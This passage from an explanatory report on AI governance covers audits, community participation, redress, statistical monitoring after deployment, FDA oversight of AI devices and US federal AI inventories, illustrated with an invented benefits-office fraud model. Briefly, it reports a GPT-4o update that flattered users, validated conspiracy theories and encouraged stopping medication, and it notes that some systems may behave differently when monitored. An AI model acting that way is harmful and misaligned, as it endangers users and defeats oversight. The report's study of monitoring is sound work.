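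Publishing an audit doesn't guarantee that organisations will act on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 of the sepsis model. According to Wong and colleagues, the University of Michigan's own hospital relied on version 1 for alerts until it introduced version 2, apparently in November 2024.

### The case for assessing from inside

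An organisation's own staff can see the code, the training data and the plans, and talk frankly to the people who made the decisions. They can also start before launch, when changing the target requires a few weeks of work instead of a national recall. An outside auditor of the child-welfare model could only recommend a different approach to a ministry already using the model. Bogen adds that insiders can experiment with remedies, and that later auditors can verify what insiders have documented.

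She also cites research finding that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations. Lawyers may discourage staff from writing problems down, in case a court later asks for the documents. I would therefore not accept an internal assessment as proof that a system is safe, but an organisation that skips one will find its problems later, after they have done more harm to other people.

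The sepsis studies suggest that a deployer testing a supplier's product can have much of an insider's access and much of an outsider's independence, as long as the managers who bought the product can't suppress the result. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's product had every patient's records because they worked at the hospital, and they had no product of their own to defend. Mass General Brigham went further by testing version 2 on 198,494 encounters before deciding whether to show clinicians its alerts.

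A benefits office could arrange an independent audit of its fraud model. It would run the model in the background for three months and log every score, while case handlers chose files as before. An outside auditor, paid in advance and free to publish, would then recheck a random sample of the files and the calculations. The office would have to agree to those terms before anyone knew the results.

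## Evidence from affected people and communities

An auditor who rechecked every file at the invented benefits office would learn nothing about eligible residents who never applied, because they have no files. Someone has to ask these residents what happened or give them a way to report it.

### Harm that error rates miss

Community-level harm is damage to a group or place that cannot be seen in any single decision. It can arise even if a model makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere. Suppose that, on the two housing estates and in the rest of the city alike, 5% of applications are incorrect and the fraud model wrongly flags 7.4% of the correct ones. The estates have 10,000 households and send in 1,000 applications a month. The rest of the city has 300,000 households and sends in 9,000.

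Over a year, the office wrongly investigates 840 households on the estates, or one in 12, and 7,560 elsewhere, or one in 40. If the false flags fall at random on different households, an estate resident who knows ten neighbouring households has a 58% chance of knowing at least one that the office wrongly investigated, compared with 23% elsewhere. An assessor who split the error table by area would see the same false positive rate in both.

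Suppose that, each month, 100 of the 950 estate residents who would have sent in correct applications decide not to apply. The office then wrongly flags about 63 estate applications instead of 70, so its precision there rises from 30% to 32%. Its figures have improved because people have given up money they were entitled to. The office would notice this only if it compared the number of applications with an estimate of how many residents are eligible.

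Surveillance can have a similar effect on people who never become the subject of a decision. In oral evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025), the ethicist David Leslie warned of surveillance's chilling effect on freedom of expression and assembly. The error rate of a face-recognition system does not count people who stay away from a protest because of the cameras.

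NIST distinguishes harm to people, harm to organisations and harm to ecosystems, such as the financial system or the natural environment. Harm to people includes harm to individuals, communities and society. For the benefits office, a missed rent payment is harm to an individual, lost trust on the estates is harm to a community, and a lawsuit is harm to the organisation. The distinction is useful because one event can belong in several categories. An office that records a newspaper story about the estates only as a risk to its reputation has left out the harm to residents. But NIST's example of harm to a group is discrimination, so an assessor might only compare error rates between groups and miss other harms, such as lost trust.

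### Who speaks, and when

| Method | Who speaks | When | Can the answer change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | People who attend a meeting or answer a notice | Ideally before design or purchase | Only if the office has not yet committed itself |
| Panel with a role in approval | Appointed members | Before purchase, and at later reviews | Yes, if the law makes approval depend on the panel's review |
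| Interviews | People the interviewer finds, including those who never applied | At any time | Only if whoever ordered the interviews acts on them |
| Complaints and appeals | People who know about a decision and contest it | After the decision | Usually only in that person's case |
| Public reporting system | Anyone who believes the system harmed them | Throughout use | Yes, if somebody has agreed to act on patterns |

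The timing of a consultation largely determines what people can influence. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch urge US states to ask first whether they should use AI at all. They think too many leaders skip that question and go straight to how to introduce AI. If a benefits office first consults residents after signing a contract for an AI model, residents may get a clearer letter about investigations but are unlikely to get the model cancelled.

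The main problem with interviews is deciding whom to invite. The office's records list only people who applied, so the office should also invite people from randomly chosen addresses on the estates.

Residents may also need help from specialists. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study with a municipality, found the information in public algorithm registers too abstract to be meaningful to outsiders. The researchers warn that merely declaring that a risk assessment exists may give the public a false sense of security. They want more involvement from ombudsmen, civil society groups and journalists, who can use the information on other people's behalf.

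### Participation in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined what public bodies did with community input in three US cases. They analysed 22 documents: eight on a child-welfare model in Allegheny County, seven on police face recognition in Detroit and seven on surveillance rules in Oakland. For each document, they coded who speaks, how the document describes people's input and which known objections are missing.

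Allegheny County began using its model in 2016 to score families after calls to a child-abuse hotline. The county described community engagement as a priority and cited six meetings about the project. Its process evaluation lists staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as stakeholders, but none of the documents shows that affected families took part. In separate research, families had objected that the model treated poverty as a sign of mistreatment. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that recorded this objection as something to consider or reject.

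Detroit's police signed a contract for face recognition in 2017 without public input or council approval. Opponents spoke at several council hearings, and in September 2020 the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly White cities were banning it. The council extended the contract anyway. In 2021, in response to the campaign, it passed an ordinance that requires a hearing and a vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. But the police can bypass the vote in "exigent circumstances", a term they define themselves.

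Oakland set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port. The commission can't veto surveillance technology, but the city council must consider its recommendation and determine that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs before approving any. The commission's nine members are volunteers without full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had withheld documents the commission requested.

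Pandey and Saxena conclude that public bodies tend to record the kinds of input that fit their forms and to filter out demands not to use a system at all. They attribute Oakland's better result to four conditions:

- the law provided for a binding refusal before any particular consultation began;
- the oversight body was legally independent of the police;
- the city had to justify the technology;
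- it had to report every year.

Three cases can't establish that these conditions made the difference. The researchers chose the cases for their differences, and they settled coding disagreements by discussion, without measuring how often they had agreed. For the Detroit hearing, they relied on a public radio report, which includes only what a journalist selected and may differ from the council's minutes. They also don't count the purchases Oakland refused or changed, so the study is better evidence of who had formal power than of what happened to the systems.

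### Complaints and redress in the United Kingdom

A complaint can get one person's payments restarted, but only if that person knows there is something to complain about. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concludes that people often do not know AI is affecting them, and that gaps in the law will leave some without redress. The committee, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, took over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. The harms it heard about included software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

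Even someone who knows about the AI may not know where to go for help. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities related to AI, and none is dedicated to it. Developers can also pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, though the committee thinks these organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

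The Joint Committee on Human Rights made 20 recommendations. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that organisations would have to disclose when they use a system with significant effects on people and explain what they use it for. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) also calls for a single independent body to which people could take concerns. The government was due to respond by 14 November but had published no response by 17 November.

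This evidence comes from experts, campaigners, companies, regulators and a minister. It can establish that the routes to redress have gaps, but it doesn't measure how many people fail to get redress as a result.

The invented benefits office wrongly flags 700 households each month. Suppose that 30% of them know that a model selected them, and that 10% of those who know complain about it. The office would get 21 complaints a month. If it told all 700 households and the same share complained, it would get 70. In either case, a complaints team that settles each complaint separately may never notice that a quarter of them come from the two estates.

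### From single reports to a pattern

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports of bad experiences from people affected by a particular AI system. An administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a charity. A developer can repair the system quickly but may ignore the results, while an outsider can publish them but may run out of money.

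Dai and colleagues contrast two existing US databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement action or law that those complaints have prompted. Health officials monitor reports of vaccine side effects for unusually frequent problems and have discovered several that way.

The statistical method comes from Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. A local charity could apply it to the fraud model as follows:

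1. **Collect reports.** Applicants tell the charity that the office froze their payments although their application was correct, and say which of the city's ten areas they live in.
2. **Find each area's normal share.** The estates, which count as one area, send in 10% of all applications.
3. **Choose an excess to test for.** The charity tests whether any area's share of reports is more than β = 1.5 times its share of applications. For the estates, that means more than 15% of reports.
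4. **Test after each report.** After 300 reports, 75 have come from the estates. A true share of 15% would produce 45 on average. If the charity tested one area once, 53 would be enough to rule out chance at the 10% level. Testing ten areas after every report gives chance many more opportunities to raise a false alarm, so one version of the test requires 73 at this point. The estates exceed that too.
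5. **Allow for uneven reporting.** Let b be the most that reports per actual harm on the estates could exceed the city average, as a ratio. The rate of harm on the estates is then at least β / b times the average. If b is 1.25, this is 1.5 / 1.25, or 1.2 times.
6. **Act.** The charity asks the office to have an outsider recheck a random sample of files from the estates.

The fifth step depends on how readily residents of the estates report harm compared with the average, which can't be calculated from the reports alone. If the charity has a branch on the estates and residents report 1.5 times as readily as average, the lower limit falls to 1.0 and the test no longer demonstrates any extra harm. Fear of the office would have the opposite effect. If residents suffered twice the average rate of harm but were half as likely to report it, they would send in exactly 10% of reports and nobody would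 notice the extra harm. The charity could estimate the difference in reporting rates by phoning a random sample of flagged applicants in each area and asking whether the office had frozen their payments wrongly and whether they had reported it.

This method also misses people who have stopped applying, because step two counts only applicants. To include them, the charity would have to accept their reports and use each area's share of eligible residents instead of its share of applicants.

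Dai and colleagues tried the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the excess tested for. The earliest alarm would have come on 22 February 2021. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, so this doesn't show that the method would have discovered it.

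They also simulated reports from people whom three large US mortgage lenders had turned down in 2019. They wanted to find groups in which lenders refused applicants with healthy debt levels unusually often. The table gives average results for an excess of 1.4. The last figure in each cell is the true rate of such refusals in the first group flagged, relative to the average.

| Who reports most readily | Faster test | More cautious test |
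|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy debt levels | 316 reports, 1.69 | 1,542 reports, 1.77 |
| Everyone equally | 163 reports, 1.62 | 1,073 reports, 1.72 |
| Applicants with the worst debt levels | 95 reports, 1.47 | 718 reports, 1.68 |

When many reports came from people the lender may have had good reason to refuse, the alarm came sooner, but the groups it flagged were less severely affected. These groups were still worse off than average in every row, which is encouraging, but real reports may not follow any of these patterns.

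The small number of reports is also a practical obstacle. At 21 a month, the charity would need more than 14 months to collect 300. If the office told everyone about the model and 70 people a month reported, the charity would need just over four months.

### When consultation changes a decision

Pandey and Saxena argue that participation can make a harmful decision look like one the community agreed to, because the agency can truthfully say it consulted people. Their cases give this some support. Allegheny County could cite six meetings even though it had not recorded the families' main objection, and Detroit's council heard the opposition three years after the police had signed the contract. They also cite a review of more than 80 papers, which found that most participatory AI projects consulted people without giving them a say in the decision.

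Public pressure has changed other decisions. Detroit's campaigners lost the vote on the contract but got an ordinance. Dai and colleagues report that FairFare, a tool that pools ride-hailing drivers' pay data, led directly to legislation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model about a week after releasing it, because users had complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. In Amsterdam, a client council opposed a welfare-fraud model, but the city piloted it anyway and dropped it only after poor results, as a later section describes.

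The OpenAI case is weak evidence of what a benefits office would do. Unlike dissatisfied ChatGPT users, who can switch to a competitor, benefit applicants have no other office to go to. A letter about frozen payments is also rarely shared as widely as the funny or alarming screenshots that ChatGPT users posted.

The criticism is therefore strongest where an agency has already committed itself and is free to ignore the answers. It is a poor reason not to ask people, since the office would then know even less about why residents have stopped applying. But a panel with binding power could block a useful system, and its members may not speak for everyone affected. Applicants who would get their money sooner because staff check fewer forms are unlikely to attend a hearing about surveillance. Oakland's arrangement handles these risks reasonably well, because the panel must review the technology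 first but elected councillors make the final decision.

Even where no such law applies, a benefits office could hold its consultation before signing a contract and announce beforehand which findings would make it abandon the model. It could also publish every request not to use the model, together with its reply.

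## Monitoring performance after deployment

A model can pass every test before launch, have the support of the people it affects, and still get worse in use. Complaints may eventually show this, but the hypothetical benefits office can find out sooner by measuring the model's results every month.

### Why a system that passed its tests can fail later

The applications can change. Suppose a factory closes and 800 former shift workers apply in one month. Their last payslips include redundancy pay and back pay, which were rare in the firm's training data, so the model may flag many correct applications. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of cases changes but the link between a case and its outcome does not.

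A change in that link is called concept drift. If the government doubles the savings an applicant may have, many people whom the old rule excluded now qualify, but the model keeps flagging them. The office could spot the effect of the factory closure by comparing this month's applications with last year's, even before it knew which ones were wrong. That comparison would not reveal the effect of the new savings rule, because the applications would look the same as before, so the office has to check outcomes to detect it.

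The supplier can also change the model. If an update raises every score slightly and the office keeps its cut-off, monthly flags could jump from 1,000 to 1,500. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (2026), a review of medical AI, recommends keeping a local reference set and rescoring it on a schedule. The office could use 500 old applications with settled answers. Since those applications never change, a lasting change in their scores must come from the software. For the same reason, the set can't reveal the effects of a factory closure or a new savings rule.

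Staff may start to use the system differently. For example, busy case handlers may begin to trust the flags and wrongly confirm one in ten of the 700 correct applications that the model flags. Recorded precision would then rise from 30% to 37%, but 70 more people a month would lose money they are due. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US health-care safety nonprofit ECRI, described a similar problem with X-rays, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at every image, but the clinician may only glance at it, and the requirement doesn't measure how often clinicians catch the software's errors. The benefits office therefore needs a second handler to reinvestigate some cases without seeing the score or the first ruling.

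The model's own decisions can distort the data, too. Suppose the office receives 1,000 applications from the two housing estates and 1,000 from another area, and 5% of each group are wrong. It checks 120 applications from the estates and 80 from the other area, all chosen at random, and finds 6 and 4 errors. If it divides the next 200 checks in proportion to those errors, it will again check 120 and 80. Its records will keep showing 50% more errors on the estates, although the error rates are the same. A model trained on those records would learn the false difference.

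Feedback can also make a useful system look inaccurate. If a flag leads to a phone call and the applicant corrects the form before the handler rules on it, the file shows a correct application and the flag looks false. The office should therefore keep a copy of the form as it was when the model scored it.

### Missed cases stay invisible without a random sample

After launch, as before it, checks on flagged applications reveal the model's precision but not the errors it misses. Suppose people start misreporting income from delivery apps, a kind of error that the model never learned to recognise:

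| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged but right | 700 | 700 |
| Not flagged but wrong | 200 | 800 |
| Not flagged and right | 8,800 | 8,200 |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 27% |

An office that investigates only flagged applications sees the same 300 and 700 in both months. It has to investigate a random sample of the 9,000 unflagged applications to notice the difference. If it checks 450 a month, it should find about 10 wrong ones before the change and about 40 after.

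Small declines are harder to detect. If the office finds 10 wrong applications among the 450, the 95% confidence interval for the total number missed is about 96 to 365. Taking the 300 correct flags as known, sensitivity could be from 45% to 76%. After six months of similar results, the range narrows to between 54% and 66%.

Checking the sample burdens people whom nobody suspects of anything, so the office should use existing records where it can and keep paying applicants during the check.

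*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes the same method for software that clears X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually audit X-ray reports by looking for disagreements between readers, but no human has read these images. The paper therefore suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software reported as normal.

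### How many checks it takes to notice a decline

Suppose the model's precision falls from 30% to 24%, just below the office's minimum of 25%. Out of 1,000 flags, 760 are now false instead of 700. Handlers still check every flag quickly, but a second handler thoroughly investigates one flag in five, chosen at random. The office uses only these thorough investigations to monitor precision.

The office accepts a 5% chance of raising an alarm when precision is still 30%, and wants an 80% chance of raising one when precision has dropped to 24%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of investigated flags it needs is

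n = [(1.645 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.842 × √(0.24 × 0.76)) / (0.30 − 0.24)]²

or about 345. How long that takes depends on the size of the group:

| | Flags a month | Investigated | Months to reach 345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 1.7 |
| Group A | 640 | 128 | 2.7 |
| Group B | 360 | 72 | 4.8 |

If precision falls only in group B, the office needs nearly five months to detect the drop, and by then it has wrongly flagged about 100 more of that group's households than it would have at the old precision. Overall precision might not show the drop, because it would still be 30% if group B's precision fell to 24% while group A's rose to about 33%. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable overall results can conceal drift in vulnerable groups.

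The office could divide its 200 investigations equally between the groups and have an answer for each in about three and a half months. It could also investigate every flag in group B and have enough cases in under a month. But that group already bears a disproportionate share of the false flags, so the extra investigations should not involve more interviews or frozen payments.

The size of the decline matters even more than the size of the group. The office needs about 1,410 investigated flags, or seven months' worth, to detect a drop in precision from 30% to 27%. When the simplified form cut precision to 14%, about 45 flags would have been enough, or little more than a week's worth.

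### Control charts: late alarms and false alarms

The figure of 345 assumes that the office runs one test. If it runs a new test at the 5% significance level every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Engineers developed control charts in the 1920s to handle this problem in factories, where they also measured the same thing repeatedly.

The simplest chart shows each month's precision, with a line at the normal 30% and a lower limit that triggers an alarm. With 200 investigations a month, chance alone gives monthly precision a standard deviation of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. A limit three standard deviations below normal is 20.3%, and a limit two below is 23.5%.

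A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small shortfalls that would not trigger an alarm individually. The midpoint between 30% and 24% is 27%, or 54 wrong applications among 200 investigated flags. Each month, the office subtracts the number of wrong applications it found from 54 and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 13. Suppose it finds 50, 49 and 48 wrong applications in three consecutive months. The total rises to 4, then 9, then 15, which triggers an alarm in the third month, although precision never fell below 23.5%.

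The approximate average waits are:

| Alarm rule | Until a false alarm, if nothing changes | Until an alarm, after a fall to 24% |
|---|---|---|
| One month below 20.3% | Over 80 years | 9 to 10 months |
| One month below 23.5% | About 3 years | About 2 months |
| Running total of 13 | Over 15 years | About 3 months |

Each month of delay means 60 more false flags, so the limit of 20.3% could put hundreds of households through a needless check. The limit of 23.5% looks better for a single chart. But an office that tracks six measures for five groups has 30 charts, and with limits this tight it would get a false alarm roughly every six weeks, so staff might start ignoring the alarms. The cumulative chart is a good compromise because it takes about a month longer than the tighter limit to detect the decline but raises far fewer false alarms.

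A control chart shows only changes from its baseline, which may be poor, so the office also needs a fixed minimum, such as its 25%.

### Writing the monitoring plan

For precision, the office could write the plan in seven steps:

1. Measure: the share of flagged applications that are wrong, overall and in each group.
2. Data source: thorough investigations of a random fifth of flags, by handlers who have seen neither the score nor the first ruling.
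3. Baseline: 30%, from the 1,000 or so checks of the model's choices in the trial before launch. This figure could be off by about three points either way, so the office reviews it after six months.
4. Frequency: every month, with an extra check after any change to the software, the form or the benefit rules.
5. Alarm threshold: a running total of 13, or precision below 25% over a whole quarter.
6. Responsible person: a named analyst reports the result, and the head of the benefits service decides what to do. Each has a deputy.
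7. Action: a fixed response to each alarm, up to switching the model off.

*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) similarly recommends monthly reviews for routine monitoring and closer attention after meaningful updates. It also advises setting minimum sample sizes, which would keep the office from drawing strong conclusions from 15 cases in a small group.

Precision alone would miss most of the failures described above. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) lists other useful indicators, including the volume of alerts and how often staff override them. The office's plan might include these measures, with invented thresholds:

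| Measure | Data source | Baseline | Frequency | Alarm | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 450 random unflagged applications | About 10 wrong | Monthly | 20 or more wrong | Analyst |
| Number of flags | System log | 250 a week | Weekly | Below 200 or above 300 | Analyst |
| Scores on the reference set | 500 old applications | Scores at launch | Monthly and after updates | Any application gains or loses a flag | Contract manager |
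| Flags that handlers reject | First rulings | 70% | Monthly | Below 60% or above 80% | Team leader |
| Applications from the estates | Application log | 1,000 a month | Monthly | Below 930 two months in a row | Head of service |

Some outcomes arrive too late for a monthly review. For example, the office may wait a year for the tax records it needs to settle a case. *TRIAGE* recommends watching proxies in the meantime, such as the distribution of scores and inputs, and periodically retesting the model on new cases. A shift in the scores doesn't prove that the model has become worse, but it can help the analyst decide what to investigate.

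When an alarm sounds, the analyst has a week to look for a cause, such as a new form, a missing data field or a software update. If the decline is real, the office stops freezing the payments of flagged applicants and phones them instead. If precision stays below 25% for a quarter, the head of service switches the model off. The analyst on duty can suspend the model immediately if there is a sudden fault, such as twice as many flags after an update. The office restarts the model only after it has passed a new test and an official outside the benefits service has signed off on the result.

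An organisation can realistically switch off a model only if it has an alternative. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) calls for a defined way to return to an earlier version or to work without AI. If the benefits office has moved its most experienced handlers to other jobs, it may keep a bad model because nobody else can choose which files to check. For one week a year, the office could have handlers practise choosing files without the model, which would also give it a fresh comparison between their choices and the model's.

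### What practitioners told NIST

Few organisations have a ready-made monitoring plan to copy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), which NIST published in March as NIST AI 800-4, describes the difficulties practitioners face. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into themes.

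The result is six categories of monitoring, each with its own gaps and barriers:

| Category | What an organisation monitors | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Setting baselines and thresholds, detecting drift, getting reliable true answers, tracking results for long enough |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across several systems, hidden labour costs |
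| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on feedback between them, poor knowledge of who uses a system and why |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Systems that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and other rules | Complex and changing rules, little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Few measures of benefit, incident reports that miss widely spread harm |

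Other problems affect all six categories. Participants described a lack of trusted standards, poor sharing of information between suppliers and customers, and new versions that arrive faster than staff can check them. Monitoring costs money, requires scarce experts and can invade users' privacy. Competition pushes companies to release products quickly, and they have little incentive to report incidents. Participants had not settled who should monitor a system or how often, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous.

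One participant also found it unclear what organisations plan to do after they detect an anomaly, so the benefits office should decide in advance how it will respond.

Because the document gathers opinions, it can't show how many organisations lack a baseline, how much harm results or which monitoring method works best. Human factors came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject, but the people who attended may simply have been more interested in it. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are only near-verbatim. The focus was also on generative AI, whose text or images often can't be checked against a single correct answer. The fraud model is easier to monitor because a handler can find out whether an application is wrong.

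### Medical devices and planned changes

AI monitoring is most developed in medicine, where regulators already had systems for tracking faulty devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024, according to Babic and colleagues. The FDA has a fairly settled approach to how manufacturers can change a device, but it is still working out how to measure performance in hospitals.

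FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in final form in August 2025, lets a manufacturer get changes approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what their effects could be. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer then doesn't need a new submission for each change it covers. For example, a company could plan to retrain a stroke detector every six months and release the new version only if it still finds 90% of strokes on every major type of scanner.

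A change plan is a good model for supplier updates in other fields, because the company sets the test before it knows the result. But the plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to the device, so it doesn't reveal whether patients have changed or doctors have stopped reading the alerts. The FDA's document on these plans is also guidance, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

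The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) sought ideas on the real-world performance of AI devices. It noted that many are evaluated mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions change. The agency asked what should trigger further assessment and how organisations respond when performance declines. The request did not propose any policy, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

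The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, including their monitoring, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it received more than 500 comments.

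ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to do this, but gave no timetable. In radiology, hospitals often rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and adverse event reports, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026).

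### How well adverse event reports catch AI faults

US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices.

Two product types, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. According to the study's text, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but in its table the top four product types account for 82%. Both reported deaths were apparently unrelated to the device. None of the reports gives the location of the event, and 32% have no date. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so a large number of reports may only mean that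 a product is widely used or that its manufacturer reports problems conscientiously.

Another study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found adverse event reports for only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The other devices may be safe, or nobody may have reported their faults.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, provide a better test, because they also looked at which of 903 devices had been recalled by August 2024. Their figures produce this table:

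| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in MAUDE | 14 | 38 | 52 |
| No reports in MAUDE | 29 | 822 | 851 |
| Total | 43 | 860 | 903 |

If used to detect recalls, the database would have a sensitivity of 33%, missing two thirds of the recalled devices, and a precision of 27%. The reports still contain useful information, since a device with reports was about eight times as likely to have had a recall as one without. Safety notices from 18 European countries covered another seven recalled devices, which left 22 of the 43 without a warning in either source.

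Reports could be worse at giving early warning than the analysis suggests, because it also counted reports that came after the recall. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of AI faults. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware, so some recalls may have had nothing to do with the AI. Some devices that stayed on the market may also be faulty.

Babic and colleagues explain why better forms alone would not solve the problem. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong about the group, but no single patient's result proves it, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. Likewise, no single false flag at the benefits office could show that precision had dropped from 30% to 24%. Incident reports are useful for sudden failures, such as an emergency alert that never arrives,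 but somebody has to count results across many cases to find a gradual decline.

They suggest that manufacturers report every three months on a device's performance in different groups and on significant changes to its training data or the conditions in which people use it. That would help, but manufacturers can report only what they know, and hospitals hold the records of patients' outcomes.

### When the supplier has the model and the user has the outcomes

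Knowledge is divided in the same way between the firm and the benefits office. The firm knows when it changes the model and can see whether other cities have similar problems, while the office knows which applications turned out to be wrong and which households went without money. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act makes the provider responsible for collecting performance data after sale, partly from deployers, whereas the US federal memorandum requires the agency to monitor its own systems. Neither arrangement works well unless the provider and the deployer share what they know.

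The contract should therefore settle at least four things:

- The firm announces each update in advance, gives it a version number and keeps the previous version available.
- The office sends back confirmed outcomes every month, including those from the random sample of unflagged applications, with codes in place of names.
- The firm warns all its customers when one of them finds a fault.
- The office can suspend the model without the firm's consent and without paying a penalty.

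Offices can monitor performance much faster if they share results. If 20 offices of the same size pooled their investigations, they would have 345 cases from group B in about a week instead of nearly five months. But pooling would hide a local problem. If group B's precision dropped to 24% in one office only, the average for all 20 would fall only from 30% to 29.7%, so each office still needs its own chart, just as each hospital in the sepsis studies needed its own cut-off.

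If something goes wrong, it may be hard to establish who was responsible. According to the diabetes review, accountability is unsettled for models that a supplier runs on its own computers, because the developer, the hospital and the clinician each control different parts of the system. It recommends naming the accountable clinician and institution, and recording the model version and output for every decision. The benefits office could do the same for every flag. Without such a log, it couldn't tell whether a payment was wrongly frozen because of an update, a mistake in its own data or a handler's decision.

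The firm and the office may both prefer not to examine the model's performance too closely. The firm could lose customers if it reported a decline, and the office might have to explain why it had frozen so many payments. An outside auditor or regulator should therefore be able to see the charts, the log and the office's rules for switching the model off.

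## Public records and surveys of what organisations do

Tests, impact assessments and monitoring charts help only if organisations produce them. Outsiders can look for evidence of this work in two sets of US records: the inventories in which federal agencies list their AI systems, and the bias audits that New York City requires some employers to post online. Both sets have many gaps. A gap can mean that an organisation didn't do the work, wasn't required to, or did it but didn't publish it.

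### Following one system through three inventories

Each entry in the federal inventory describes one use of AI, with the agency stating the system's purpose, its stage of development and whether the use is high-impact. If a high-impact system is in use, the agency also answers questions about testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and appeals.

Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611. To see what happened to individual systems, they had to find the same system in different years. This was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often rename their systems. For 2024 and 2025, they proceeded in three steps:

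1. They linked entries from the same agency whose titles matched, ignoring details such as capital letters and the word "AI". They also accepted some long titles that differed only by an addition at the end. This produced 1,162 pairs.
2. Software scored the similarity of every remaining pair within an agency. The title counted for 72% of the score, the description for 20% and the name of the bureau for 8%. An algorithm then picked the best one-to-one matches.
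3. One researcher read the 186 most promising matches and accepted 170. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" passed, while "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" did not.

The resulting 1,332 pairs cover 62% of the 2024 entries. The rest may be systems that agencies dropped, merged or renamed beyond recognition, so the results may not hold for them.

The 2024 inventory used the older labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The 2025 inventory used "high-impact", with a separate label for uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but the agency decided were not.

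| Label in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but agency decided not | Not high-impact | Blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 | 272 |
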